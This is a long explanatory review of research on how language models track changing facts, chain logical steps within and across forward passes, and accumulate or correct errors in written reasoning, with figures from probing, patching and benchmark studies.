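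A model could update a running record after each instruction, as a person might, or it could gather the instructions that affect a box only once the text names that box. To find out which happens, Tang and colleagues trained probes on CodeLlama 13B, a Meta model with extra training on program code. The probes took as input the model's internal state at the last word before the answer.

Probes that predicted where each object was were right for less than 30% of the objects the text had mentioned, compared with about 12% by chance. Probes that predicted only whether each object was in the queried box were right about 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Other probes showed that the model represented which objects the text had mentioned but hadn't organised them by box.

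The 90% figure overstates how well the probes worked, because most of the mentioned objects were not in the queried box. The probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and only 57% of the objects they predicted to be in it were actually there.

Probes of the box numbers in the instructions, where the model could also have stored each box's updated contents, found only 29% of the objects present, and 87% of the objects they reported were wrong. The model did not appear to apply the instructions one by one in successive layers at the end of the text either. If it had, a box's earlier contents should have been readable in lower layers than its final contents, but both were readable in roughly the same layers.

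The results for Llama 3.1 70B were similar. They suggest that both models gather the relevant instructions all at once, after the text names a box, but simple probes can't rule out a running record in some more complicated format.

The model handles newly added objects much like objects in the opening description. CodeLlama uses partly different attention heads for them, but both sets of heads pass on order tags in the same format. Removing an object requires a different mechanism, because the model has to avoid outputting a word that the text has linked to the box.

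### Removing an object from every box

Tang and colleagues compared how highly the model ranked each object as an answer, with and without a removal instruction. The removed object dropped in the ranking, as it should. But it also had a smaller drop when the question was about a different box.

They then looked for the signal that causes this. Probes at both the object and the box number in the instruction could detect that the object had left that particular box. Erasing this information at the object made the model name the removed object again, while erasing it at the box number did not affect the answer. The model therefore relies on a tag on the object. If the instruction removes a jar from Box 2, the tag works like "don't say jar", when it should mean "the jar is no longer in Box 2".

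In the standard test this causes no errors, because each object is in only one box. But suppose Box 0 contains a pill, and Box 3 contains a jar and another pill. If the pill is removed from Box 0 and the model is then asked what is in Box 3, the right answer is a jar and a pill. But the removal instruction has tagged the word "pill", and the tag isn't specific to Box 0, so it makes "pill" a less likely answer for Box 3 too. The model may answer only "jar", even though nothing in the text contradicts the fact that Box 3 contains a pill.

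The researchers wrote 300 texts for each of three situations in which such a tag should cause trouble. They then tried to repair the failures by erasing the tag at the object in a single layer:

| Situation | Failures, CodeLlama 13B | Failures, Llama 3.1 70B | Repaired, CodeLlama 13B | Repaired, Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from a box that doesn't contain it, then asks about the box that does | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
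| Two boxes contain a pill, and the text removes one and asks about the other | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| The text removes a peach, puts it in another box and asks about that box | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The hat example is debatable, since a reader might assume the writer got the box number wrong. The pill example is clearer, and the repair fixed about three quarters of its failures in both models. The repair worked less well for the peach in CodeLlama, probably because the model also has to apply the two instructions in the right order, and erasing a tag doesn't help with that. Llama's 50% for the peach is based on only about three failures.

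Most of this analysis used plain texts without explaining the task, and both models do badly in this format. CodeLlama listed the exact contents of a non-empty box only 13% of the time after one relevant instruction, so many experiments used only cases where its first word was correct. Llama 3.1 70B scored 29% in this format, counting empty boxes, but 91% when the prompt explained the task and gave two examples. Even then, its accuracy fell to 57% after seven relevant instructions. Examples may also change how a model tracks objects, although removed objects still dropped in the ranking for other boxes in most of the models tested with examples.

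### Redirecting a lookup after a swap

A tag on an object isn't enough to follow an instruction that names no object. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) studied such a case in four Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The contents of R and S are then swapped, and the model has to say what R contains.

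The model could update both boxes as soon as it reads the swap. Oh and Demberg found evidence that it keeps the original bindings and applies the swap when it looks up the answer. If the three boxes and their objects have the tags 0, 1 and 2, the swap amounts to a rule ρ:

ρ(0) = 1, ρ(1) = 0, ρ(2) = 2.

The question about Box R starts from tag 0. The rule changes the tag to 1, so the model fetches the object that had tag 1 in the original description, the sock. The update redirects the lookup only for the box being asked about and leaves the rest unchanged.

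One test copied internal states from a text with a different arrangement. Copying the state at the full stop after the swap mainly affected the box that the question was about. It should have changed the answers about all three boxes if the model had already worked out the new contents of each one. Copying the state at the colon before the answer had a stronger effect and worked for every box.

The researchers also found that a circuit of 38 of Gemma 2 9B's 672 attention heads was enough for 89% accuracy. The full model scored 100%, and random sets of 38 heads scored 34%, about chance. One group of heads in the circuit seemed to match the tag in the question to the tags in the story. Changing the question's tag redirected these heads' attention to the corresponding items in 47% of cases. When the researchers also changed the story's tags to match, this fell to 12%. The pattern was much weaker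 in Gemma 3 12B, and the Llama models relied more on the story's tags than on the question's.

Oh and Demberg consider their findings consistent with those of Tang and colleagues, who suspect that models gain little from keeping a running record when the instructions name the objects. But the swap names no objects, and the models still didn't seem to update the whole state, which suggests that this can't be the whole explanation. However, one relevant swap requires only one redirection. A chain of ten swaps would be a better test, since the model would have to combine them in the right order.

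### Small models trained to track a state

Language models can learn to track a changing state through their layers. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on sequences of 100 reorderings of three or five objects. The models had to give the current order after every reordering.

Even these models combined neighbouring reorderings first and then combined the results, rather than working through the steps one at a time. With eight reorderings, one layer can combine them into pairs, the next into groups of four, and a third into the total effect of all eight. Each layer doubles the number of steps covered, so 100 steps take about seven layers in principle. As a shortcut, some models also computed early on whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders. Accuracy was almost perfect up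 to about the length of the training sequences, then dropped sharply.

These results don't contradict the box experiments, because the tasks and training were very different:

| | Li and colleagues | Tang and colleagues | Oh and Demberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | 100 reorderings, written in symbols | Up to 12 instructions in English | Usually one swap in English |
| Models | Small models trained on the task | Existing models with 2 to 70 billion parameters | Existing models with 3 to 12 billion parameters |
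| What the model has to report | The full order after every step | The contents of one box at the end | The contents of one box at the end |
| How it finds the answer | Combines steps across layers | Gathers relevant instructions at the end | Redirects the lookup at the end |

How a model tracks facts probably depends most on what it has to report. Training on the full order after every step rewards a model for tracking each intermediate state. Ordinary text rarely requires this, so a model can predict most of it well without a full running record. Li and colleagues leave open whether language models use the same mechanisms for situations described in ordinary language.

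### What to expect from larger models

Prakash and colleagues found lookbacks in a model with 405 billion parameters, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same mixture of mechanisms across three model families. Newer models with a similar design probably use similar binding mechanisms.

The largest model in these studies of changing facts has 70 billion parameters, so it is harder to predict how larger models handle changes. They may still work out what is in a box only after the question, because any model that reads from left to right can't use a question that comes last until it gets there. The suppression tag seems less inevitable, since Llama 3.1 70B failed much less often than CodeLlama 13B in all three situations, although the two models also differ in their training. Both already represent which box an object has left, but that information doesn't seem to affect their answers. A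 larger model might learn to use it, especially with more training on program code, which improved object tracking in earlier research.

Before answering, current models can also list the contents of every box after each instruction. If the list is correct, the final question is about facts that no longer change, so a suppression tag should matter less. Errors like the one with the pill are therefore more likely when a model has to answer immediately. Researchers can test for them in closed models by asking about the pills, though a correct answer wouldn't show which mechanism produced it.

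## How many logical steps can a model take without writing them down?

A model can run out of layers before it reaches a conclusion, even when every rule it needs is in its context. Suppose the context contains eight rules, in shuffled order, that lead from A to I: "if A then B", "if B then C", and so on up to "if H then I". Another eight rules lead from J to R in the same way. The model reads that A is true and has to say at once whether I or R follows.

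It could start from A and follow one rule in each layer. Or it could join neighbouring rules into longer ones, so that "if A then B" and "if B then C" become "if A then C", and keep joining the results in pairs:

| Layer | Following one rule per layer | Joining segments in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | A→C, C→E, E→G, G→I |
| 2 | C | A→E, E→I |
| 3 | D | A→I |
| 4 to 7 | E, F, G, H | |
| 8 | I | |

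A model can combine n rules in about log₂ n layers by joining them in pairs, then joining the results in pairs, and so on, as the small models of Li, Guo and Andreas did with reorderings. But the model has to join many segments at once, including useless ones from the chain between J and R.

If the model can write down intermediate steps, it can output "B", then "C", and so on up to "I". Each forward pass applies only one rule, so a longer chain takes more tokens but no more layers.

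### Climbing a tree one level per layer

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) found that one small model used both methods. The model was a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters and one attention head per layer, trained on random trees of 16 nodes. Each input listed the links of a tree, then named a goal and the root, and the model had to write the path from the root to the goal. It got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

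The model works backwards from the goal, because each node has only one parent. Working forwards, it couldn't choose even the first node of the path by looking one step ahead, since a node can have two children and only one leads to the goal. The head in the first layer attaches the name of each parent to its child. In each later layer, a "deduction head" looks up the node reached so far and copies its parent to the last token position, so six layers are enough to climb five links. With the rules above, the model would start from I, find "if H then I" and copy H.

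If this account is right, the head in layer 4 supplies only the node three links above the goal, so its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that share that node. When Brinkmann and colleagues swapped the outputs of heads between such trees, the model kept close to 100% of its performance on paths of up to five links.

For longer paths, the model starts other climbs in parallel and stores the resulting path segments at token positions it doesn't otherwise need, such as commas. It then joins these segments to the one that ends at the goal. When the researchers replaced the stored segments with those from another tree, predictions on paths of up to four links were unaffected, but predictions on paths longer than five links changed considerably. In hard cases, the model falls back on favouring child nodes that aren't dead ends. Storing segments in parallel may be one reason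 filler tokens help some large models.

*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies a version of the task in which the model first writes the path from the goal to the root and then reverses it, so it doesn't have to trace the whole path in a single pass.

The trees were artificial, and the analysis covered only inputs that listed the links from the bottom of the tree up. The analysis shows that a transformer can learn to chain deductions, but not that chatbots chain them this way.

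### Working with roles instead of words

A general rule has to work whatever words fill its slots. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether Llama 3 70B could apply such rules. They gave the model two examples of a pattern made of random words, such as "cup road cup" and "leaf coin leaf", followed by "lamp fish". The pattern is ABA, so the next word should be "lamp". Other prompts used the pattern ABB. The model was right 95% of the time.

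Three groups of attention heads produce the answer. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the words within each example and mark the second "cup" as a repeat of the first item, in effect labelling it "A". In middle layers, symbolic induction heads use these labels to predict that another A comes next. In later layers, retrieval heads fetch "lamp", the word that has the role of A in the current example.

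To separate roles from words, the researchers used activation patching between prompts in which the same word had different roles. "Cup road cup" and "road cup cup" both end in "cup", but "cup" is A in the first and B in the second. Copying the states for the ABB pattern into the ABA prompt shifted the model's preference from "lamp" towards "fish", the word in role B. When the researchers switched off heads one after another, starting with those that had the largest effects, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead switched off the heads with the smallest effects in the same layers, they had to remove almost all of them to lower the probability as much.

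The labels weren't perfectly abstract, because the states still carried some information about the words themselves. Yang and colleagues suggest this might explain why a problem's subject matter affects how well models reason about it. The task also needs only one short inference, so it doesn't show how many inferences a model can chain.

### Choosing the next rule in a written proof

*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) studied five models with 4 to 30 billion parameters as they wrote out deductions from lists of facts and rules. The models were least certain when choosing which premise to use, whether to stop adding premises, and which rule to apply.

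For each decision, the researchers wrote pairs of prompts in which changing a fact or rule changed the right choice. They copied the outputs of selected heads from the original prompt's run into the altered one and measured

S = (d_patched − d_altered) / (d_original − d_altered),

where d is the model's score for the original choice minus its score for the altered one. If d is 4 in the original run, −2 in the altered run and 3.4 after patching, S is 5.4 / 6 = 0.9, so the copied heads restored 90% of the difference.

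In each model, about 3% of the attention heads (30 of 1,024 per decision in Llama 3.1 8B) restored nearly all of the difference for choosing premises and rules, and about 60 to 85% for deciding when to stop. A single head in Llama accounted for over 30% of the effect on rule choice.

Before any heads were switched off, about 65% of Qwen3-8B's inference steps and 50% of Llama's were correct. Switching off about 3% of heads, chosen from across the three decisions, reduced the share of correct steps to nearly zero in all the models, while switching off random heads did much less damage. The models still wrote in the right format but made the wrong inferences. Scores on a general-knowledge test fell too, though by less, so these heads aren't used only for logic. Some of the damage may have come from setting the heads' outputs to zero, which can put a model into a state it never normally enters.

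This circuit selects one rule per written step, so it doesn't need to chain eight rules in one pass. Many single steps were still wrong, so limited depth can't explain every failure.

### How many steps models learn to take

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured how many steps models can take without writing them down. In each problem, several branches of equal length start from the same node. The model is given the last node of one branch and has to name the first node after the shared one, which requires tracing the whole branch.

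| Model | Most steps at better than chance |
|---|---|
| Eight-layer transformer trained from scratch | 3 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with examples in the prompt and reasoning off | 7 |
| Best fine-tuned models, tested on longer branches than in training | 8 |

These are generous limits, because a model only had to do detectably better than guessing for at least one number of branches.

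The eight-layer transformer had enough layers to take more than three steps, and adding layers didn't help, because the obstacle was learning the right procedure. Each model trained on problems of a single length, and training rewarded only the final answer, not partial progress towards that procedure. Language models trained on problems with six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, but models trained on shorter problems could solve some of these longer ones.

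Xu and colleagues contrast this with an experiment by Saparov and colleagues, who trained small transformers on a mix of short and long problems. Those transformers learned to take at least 15 steps in one pass almost perfectly. When Xu's group instead taught models to write out each step, the models solved 20-step problems after only 20 training updates.

GPT-6 Astra, which chains facts much better than earlier models, came out after these tests and may have a higher limit.

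### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Even perfect training can't remove every limit on what a model can compute in one forward pass. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that a forward pass can compute only functions that a class of circuits called TC⁰ can also compute. These circuits have the same number of layers for inputs of any length, and their size grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Their gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 when most of its inputs are 1. The proof assumes that the transformer also has a fixed number of layers and that the precision of its numbers, in bits, grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. The paper attributes the limit to the parallel design that makes training on a massive scale practical.

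TC⁰ still includes many problems, among them counting, sorting, multiplication and division (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026, *Ceiling of a Task*). It also includes parity, the problem of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. Pan and colleagues say a constant-depth transformer can't solve parity, but that is true only if its precision stays constant as the input grows.

Writing removes the limit because, as *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) puts it, writing a result resets its depth to zero. The paper proves that T written steps are enough to simulate any circuit with T gates. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) works out what smaller amounts of writing add, *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises the result for polynomial amounts, and *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026)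 covers unlimited writing:

| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None, or a fixed number | At most TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most problems that need memory of about log n |
| About n | At least everything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in a time bounded by a power of n |
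| Unlimited | Anything a computer can compute |

These results show what a transformer could do with the right weights, which training may not find. But trained models do learn to use written steps. Pan and colleagues describe "iteration heads", which attend to the last written result, such as "Step 4", so the model can produce the next one, "Step 5".

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) quantifies the depth argument by measuring the longest sequence of computations a model can make between one readable token and the next. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), which proposes its own version of the measure, notes that this length is proportional to the number of layers in a standard transformer.

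The theory doesn't predict failure at eight rules or any other particular length. A 30-layer model could in principle cover about a billion rules by joining segments in pairs, if it had room for all the segments and had learned the method. The limits of five and seven steps that Xu and colleagues measured must therefore have some other cause.

### The word problem of a group

The standard test of this theory is an algebra task called the word problem. It uses a group, which is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as all the ways to reorder five objects. Given a list of these operations, the model must find the single operation that has the same effect as doing all of them in order. The order usually matters. For example, swapping the first two letters of ABC and then the last two gives BCA, but making the swaps in the opposite order gives CAB.

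Researchers can change the difficulty by changing the group. In the group Z₆₀, the operations work like adding minutes on a clock. Their order doesn't matter, so a shallow circuit only has to find the total. The group A₅ contains the 60 reorderings of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. If TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹, as is widely believed but not proved, no transformer of fixed depth can do noticeably better on long random lists from A₅ than guessing, which is right one time in 60 (1.7%).

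He and colleagues trained small transformers on lists of operations from A₅. Models that wrote the running result after every operation got every length up to 128 right. Other models were given the right running result at every position during training but had to answer in one pass. They could track about 8 operations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. This is far more than one operation per layer, but it grows more slowly than joining in pairs would allow. Joining in pairs could double the number of operations with each added layer, which would multiply it by 16 from four layers to eight, but the models' number rose by a factor of less than four.

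Eight layers were therefore enough for about 110 operations here but only three steps in the branch problems. The tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison, but much of the gap may come from the running results supplied in training. He and colleagues also found a clear case where training fell short of what the layers allow. A shallow circuit can solve the word problem of the group A₄ × Z₅ perfectly, but trained models without written steps got only a quarter of the longest lists right.

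Another of their experiments is harder to explain by depth. Four-layer models that wrote down only every second running result, or fewer, stayed at chance on A₅. Each written step required combining just a few operations, which other four-layer models could do in one pass, so this also looks like a failure of training.

### What erasing a chain of thought proves

He and colleagues also let models write their chain of thought, then replaced it with text that carried none of its content, such as filler or random tokens, and made the models answer immediately. The small models that had scored 100% on A₅ fell to between 1.5 and 1.9%, which is chance. Models trained further with rewards only for correct final answers also fell to chance.

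Accuracy fell to chance even on lists of eight operations. Other four-layer models could solve lists that short without writing anything, so at this length the result shows only that these particular models depended on their chains. According to the theory, every transformer would fail on long enough lists if the conjecture is true.

The same caution applies to larger models. With its full chain, Qwen3-32B solved 62% of A₅ problems with four operations and 29% of those with eight. Without the chain's content, no Qwen3 model scored above 3%. But these models did equally badly on Z₆₀, which a shallow circuit can solve, so the theoretical limit can't explain their low scores.

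Four open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters lost 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition-style math problems, when filler replaced their written reasoning. Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on the 2024 AIME, an American school math competition, and 69 points on the 2025 one. The filler was as long as the original reasoning, so the models needed something in the text beyond the extra tokens.

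What they needed may often have been the answer itself. The researchers kept only the beginning of each chain that Qwen3-32B wrote for the 2024 AIME:

| Part of the chain kept | Accuracy | Chains that already contained the answer |
|---|---|---|
| First 25% | 13.3% | 15.8% |
| First 50% | 33.3% | 38.3% |
| First 75% | 60.0% | 68.3% |

Shuffling the sentences of a chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, probably because the model could still find the sentence that stated the answer. So erasing a chain removes the answer along with the work that led to it. A large drop in accuracy after erasing therefore doesn't show that every step was necessary. It also doesn't show that no transformer could solve these problems without writing, since nobody knows the theoretical limit for AIME or MATH-500.

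Shuffling the tokens did as much damage as erasing the chain, even though the answer was still present in 33 to 45% of cases. This doesn't show that the original order was necessary, because He and colleagues prove that two transformers can write identical chains and always answer correctly, yet react in opposite ways to shuffling. One picks the most common token and isn't affected, while the other rejects any chain in an unfamiliar format.

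### Limited depth or missing machinery?

Xu and colleagues tested fine-tuned models on branches longer than those in training. In 95% of its errors, Qwen 2.5 7B named a later node on the correct branch instead of the first. It seems to have traced the branch backwards from the end and stopped too early. The other fine-tuned models also made many errors of this kind, though the more capable ones made proportionally fewer. If models had no machinery for symbolic inference, their errors on long chains should look like guesses instead.

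This suggests that models do carry out inference steps internally, but only a limited number of them. The heads in Llama 3 70B that work with roles instead of particular words also support this view. The number of layers sets an upper limit, but the models in these experiments usually failed well below it because training hadn't taught them a procedure that used all their layers. Training on shorter chains should therefore extend what a model can do in one pass, as it did for Saparov and co-workers. Writing the steps down avoids the depth limit, but it can't correct a step that the model gets wrong. Qwen3-32B failed on more than a third of the four-operation problems even with its full chain of thought.

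## Why does a written chain of reasoning go wrong part-way?

Writing out each step gets a model past the limit of its layers, but every written step is another chance to make a mistake. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets t steps in a row right with probability pᵗ. At 99% accuracy per step, 100 steps all succeed only about 37% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this to find the number of steps H that a model can complete with a given chance of success s:

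H = ln(s) / ln(p).

For an even chance of success (s = 0.5), the formula gives:

| Accuracy per step | Number of steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects a mistake. Under those assumptions, a model would need an error rate of about one in 25 million lines to have an even chance of writing the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified. A proof checker improves the odds by rejecting faulty lines, which the model can then try to fix. Without a checker, the model has to detect its own mistakes, and those it misses can cause more.

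### How mistakes lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common words, each with a number from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total, without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A model that stayed 99% accurate on every turn would have about an even chance of getting through 69.

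Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total, and counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy still fell as the task went on, so wrong totals carried forward can't explain the drop. They then replaced the model's earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones and measured its accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were right, models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect, so the length of the text hardly affected them. But the more wrong answers the text contained, the worse they did. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, since a text full of mistakes is likely to contain another.

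Reasoning models, which developers train to write at length before answering, did much better. Qwen3 models in reasoning mode kept their accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. The training may have made them less prone to continue the pattern and more prone to work towards the right answer. Another possible reason is that the program deletes their reasoning after each turn, so they work out each answer afresh. Deleting the history also helped ordinary models.

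This test concerns mistakes in earlier answers, and a mistake within a single chain of thought may be harder to recover from. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) altered one step in a correct chain, cut the text off there and had the model continue. Some continuations reached the right answer by correcting the altered step or working around it. Those that reached a wrong answer reused more of the altered content than those that recovered, so the models had built on the error rather than made a new one.

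Strong reasoning models can still take many steps in one answer. Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps. Addition is a fairly easy case, though, because a model can add the numbers in groups instead of finishing each step before starting the next.

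### Noticing a mistake

A model may leave a mistake in place because it can't recognise it, or because it doesn't look. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tried to separate these causes by putting the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. The "blind spot" is the share of its success that a model loses when the mistake is its own:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own mistake / accuracy after the user's mistake).

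A model's blind spot is the percentage drop in its accuracy when the mistake is its own instead of a user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's mistake, but 28% of the time after its own, has a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the open models' average by 89.3%, so they could often correct their own mistakes when prompted.

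Tsui traces the problem to fine-tuning data. In the ordinary datasets, the typical example contained no correction words such as "wait" or "however". In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning a model on 5,306 examples of corrected mistakes reduced its blind spot by 76%.

However, Tsui inserted these mistakes, and they may be easier to spot than the ones models make themselves. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made and missed, and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. Models may therefore miss their own mistakes more because they can't recognise them than because they don't look for them, in which case "Wait" would help less than the main result suggests.

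Finding the mistake isn't always enough to solve the problem either. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) tested four open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4, and concluded that the main obstacle was their failure to notice errors while writing. But even when told where the error was, the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems.

Models differ widely in how they handle an error in their reasoning. In *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), some models given a faulty calculation called it a typo and redid it, while others continued from the wrong number. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed at 99% accuracy when the researchers removed steps from its reasoning or added unnecessary ones, though neither change introduces a false statement.

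### A few steps cause most of the errors

The compounding formula also treats all steps as equally difficult. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, found that a few kinds of error cause most failures. They tested four open models with up to 8 billion parameters on seven tasks that they could lengthen without requiring new skills. The tasks were tracking coin flips, joining the last letters of words, multiplying large numbers, adding and subtracting long lists, counting objects, and tracing two short computer programs.

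In the coin task, up to 50 named people each flip a coin or leave it alone, and the model writes a line for each person. With 50 people, 78.6% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors were wrong names, so the model usually failed to track its position in the list rather than misapplying the flip rule. When it multiplied by six-digit numbers, 96.3% of its errors came from using the wrong digit or shifting a partial result by the wrong number of places. Such errors became much more common as the problems grew longer, while other kinds hardly increased. As described earlier, models locate items in the middle of a long list only vaguely, which may explain the wrong names.

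Li and colleagues then examined the model's internal states just before these errors. Attention heads in the later layers carried signals for both the right and the wrong token. Among all the tokens these heads promoted, the wrong token had an average rank of 2.5 and the right one 4.3. Heads in earlier layers determined which of the two the model produced, and those that supported errors were almost entirely different from those that supported correct predictions. Switching off just one of several harmful heads raised the right token's probability by about 0.6 on average. The researchers had identified these heads from ten errors, but switching them off also corrected many of 100 new errors and left most correct predictions intact.

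The researchers turned this into an automatic correction. When the model is unusually uncertain about a token, a small classifier chooses three attention heads from a short list of those suspected of causing errors. The program switches off each in turn and takes a majority vote among the resulting predictions. Averaged over the seven tasks, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 6.8 percentage points, from 41.7% to 48.5%. Accuracy reached 61.3% when the researchers gave the program the exact locations of the errors, so finding the errors accounted for much of the remaining difficulty. The newer Qwen3-8B gained only 1.6 points, from 80.5% to 82.1%. The analysis covers ordinary step-by-step answers, and long reasoning in which a model revises its earlier steps may work differently.

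Stronger models also repeatedly get particular steps wrong. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested o4-mini, GPT-5.2 and two open reasoning models on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of n pieces must swap places on a one-dimensional board. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, and the prompt explained the winning strategy. To stop mistakes from building up in the context, the researchers asked for each move separately and showed the model only the current position. Most moves then had an error rate near zero, but in the harder versions a few had rates above 50%.

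Voting can't fix a step like that. Suppose the researchers keep asking until one answer is three votes ahead, and there is only one wrong alternative. If the model is right with probability q each time, the right answer wins with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − q)/q)³). That is 99.9% when q is 0.9, but only 23% when q is 0.4. These are GPT-5.2's success rates on the whole puzzle:

| Pieces per side | Moves | One move at a time | With voting | With LEAD |
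|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

Voting worked better for 16 pieces than for 15, which should not happen if length caused the failures. Different models also failed at largely different steps, so the puzzle alone doesn't determine which steps are hard.

LEAD is Pushkin and Abbé's remedy. When the model's votes disagree, the model plans eight moves ahead from both the current position and the one before, and the program counts votes from these plans. A bad move may lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to notice the mistake. The plans also have to agree with the moves already made. LEAD uses self-conditioning to the model's advantage, since GPT-5.2's later moves tended to be right when the first move of its plan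 was right. Part of that tendency may reflect easier starting positions, where both the first move and the later ones are more likely to be right.

### Early commitment and lasting uncertainty

If a chain usually fails at a particular point, the failure might be detectable before the model finishes. *How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) proposes two patterns of failure. In a committed failure, the model settles on a wrong approach early and follows it confidently. In persistent uncertainty, it never settles on an approach, and signs of trouble accumulate until the end.

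The researchers tell the patterns apart by how uncertain the model was about each token. A simple classifier uses these uncertainties to predict whether the final answer will be wrong. It makes one prediction from the whole chain and others from only the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. It scores 1 if it ranks every wrong answer as riskier than every right one, and roughly the failure rate if it guesses. The researchers classify the failures as committed if the score is highest for one of the early portions, and as persistent uncertainty if it is highest for the whole chain.

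For Gemma 4 31B on coding problems, the first 256 tokens gave a score of 0.43, compared with 0.37 for the whole chain. For Llama 3.1 8B on competition mathematics, the score rose from 0.76 after 128 tokens to 0.82 for the whole chain. Of the 23 combinations of model and question set, 14 showed the committed pattern and nine showed persistent uncertainty. The same model could show either pattern, depending on the question set.

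Thoria and colleagues report that their predictions held in 20 of the 23 cases. This is weaker support than it seems, because they sorted the cases largely by whether an early portion beat the whole chain and then tested the same comparison. Choosing the best of several early portions also makes a positive result more likely. The average advantage in the committed cases was only 0.013, and in most of them the margin of error included zero. Even a clear early peak wouldn't prove that the model had committed itself, because averaging over many routine later tokens could produce the same peak by diluting a useful early signal.

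The distinction matters in practice because errors are often detected by asking a model the same question several times and checking whether its answers agree. A model that has committed to a wrong approach might give the same wrong answer every time. Thoria and colleagues tested this with 15 answers per question on a set of graduate-level science questions. Agreement between answers predicted failure much better than token uncertainty did, scoring about 0.78 against 0.42. This held for all three models, including Gemma 4 31B, whose failures on these questions they had classified as committed. Combining the two signals added between 0.026 and 0.045 to the score. The two patterns are plausible descriptions of how reasoning can fail, but there is still little evidence that models fall into one or the other.

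### Too many steps

A chain can also fail when each statement in it is true, if the statements don't lead to the answer. Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025), in *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, annotated 1,080 answers by six reasoning models to questions that required combining several documents. They counted each document used as one hop and sorted the answers into seven categories. The examples here use the question "In which town is the firm that Ilse Marrow founded?", which takes two hops:

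| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Right number of hops, all correct | Finds Tern Labs, then Bodø |
| Right number, some wrong | Finds Tern Labs, then reads about another firm's location |
| Too few, all correct | Finds Tern Labs and stops |
| Too few, some wrong | Finds the wrong firm and stops |
| Too many, with irrelevant hops at the end | Finds Bodø, then reads about its county |
| Too many, with irrelevant hops earlier | Reads about Marrow's university before finding the firm |
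| Misread question | Looks for the town where Marrow lives |

Taking too many hops was the most persistent error. Irrelevant hops accompanied wrong answers more often when they came early in the chain than when they came at the end, although a model may also take early irrelevant hops because its reasoning has already gone wrong. On questions that required four hops, 45% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers contained early irrelevant hops.

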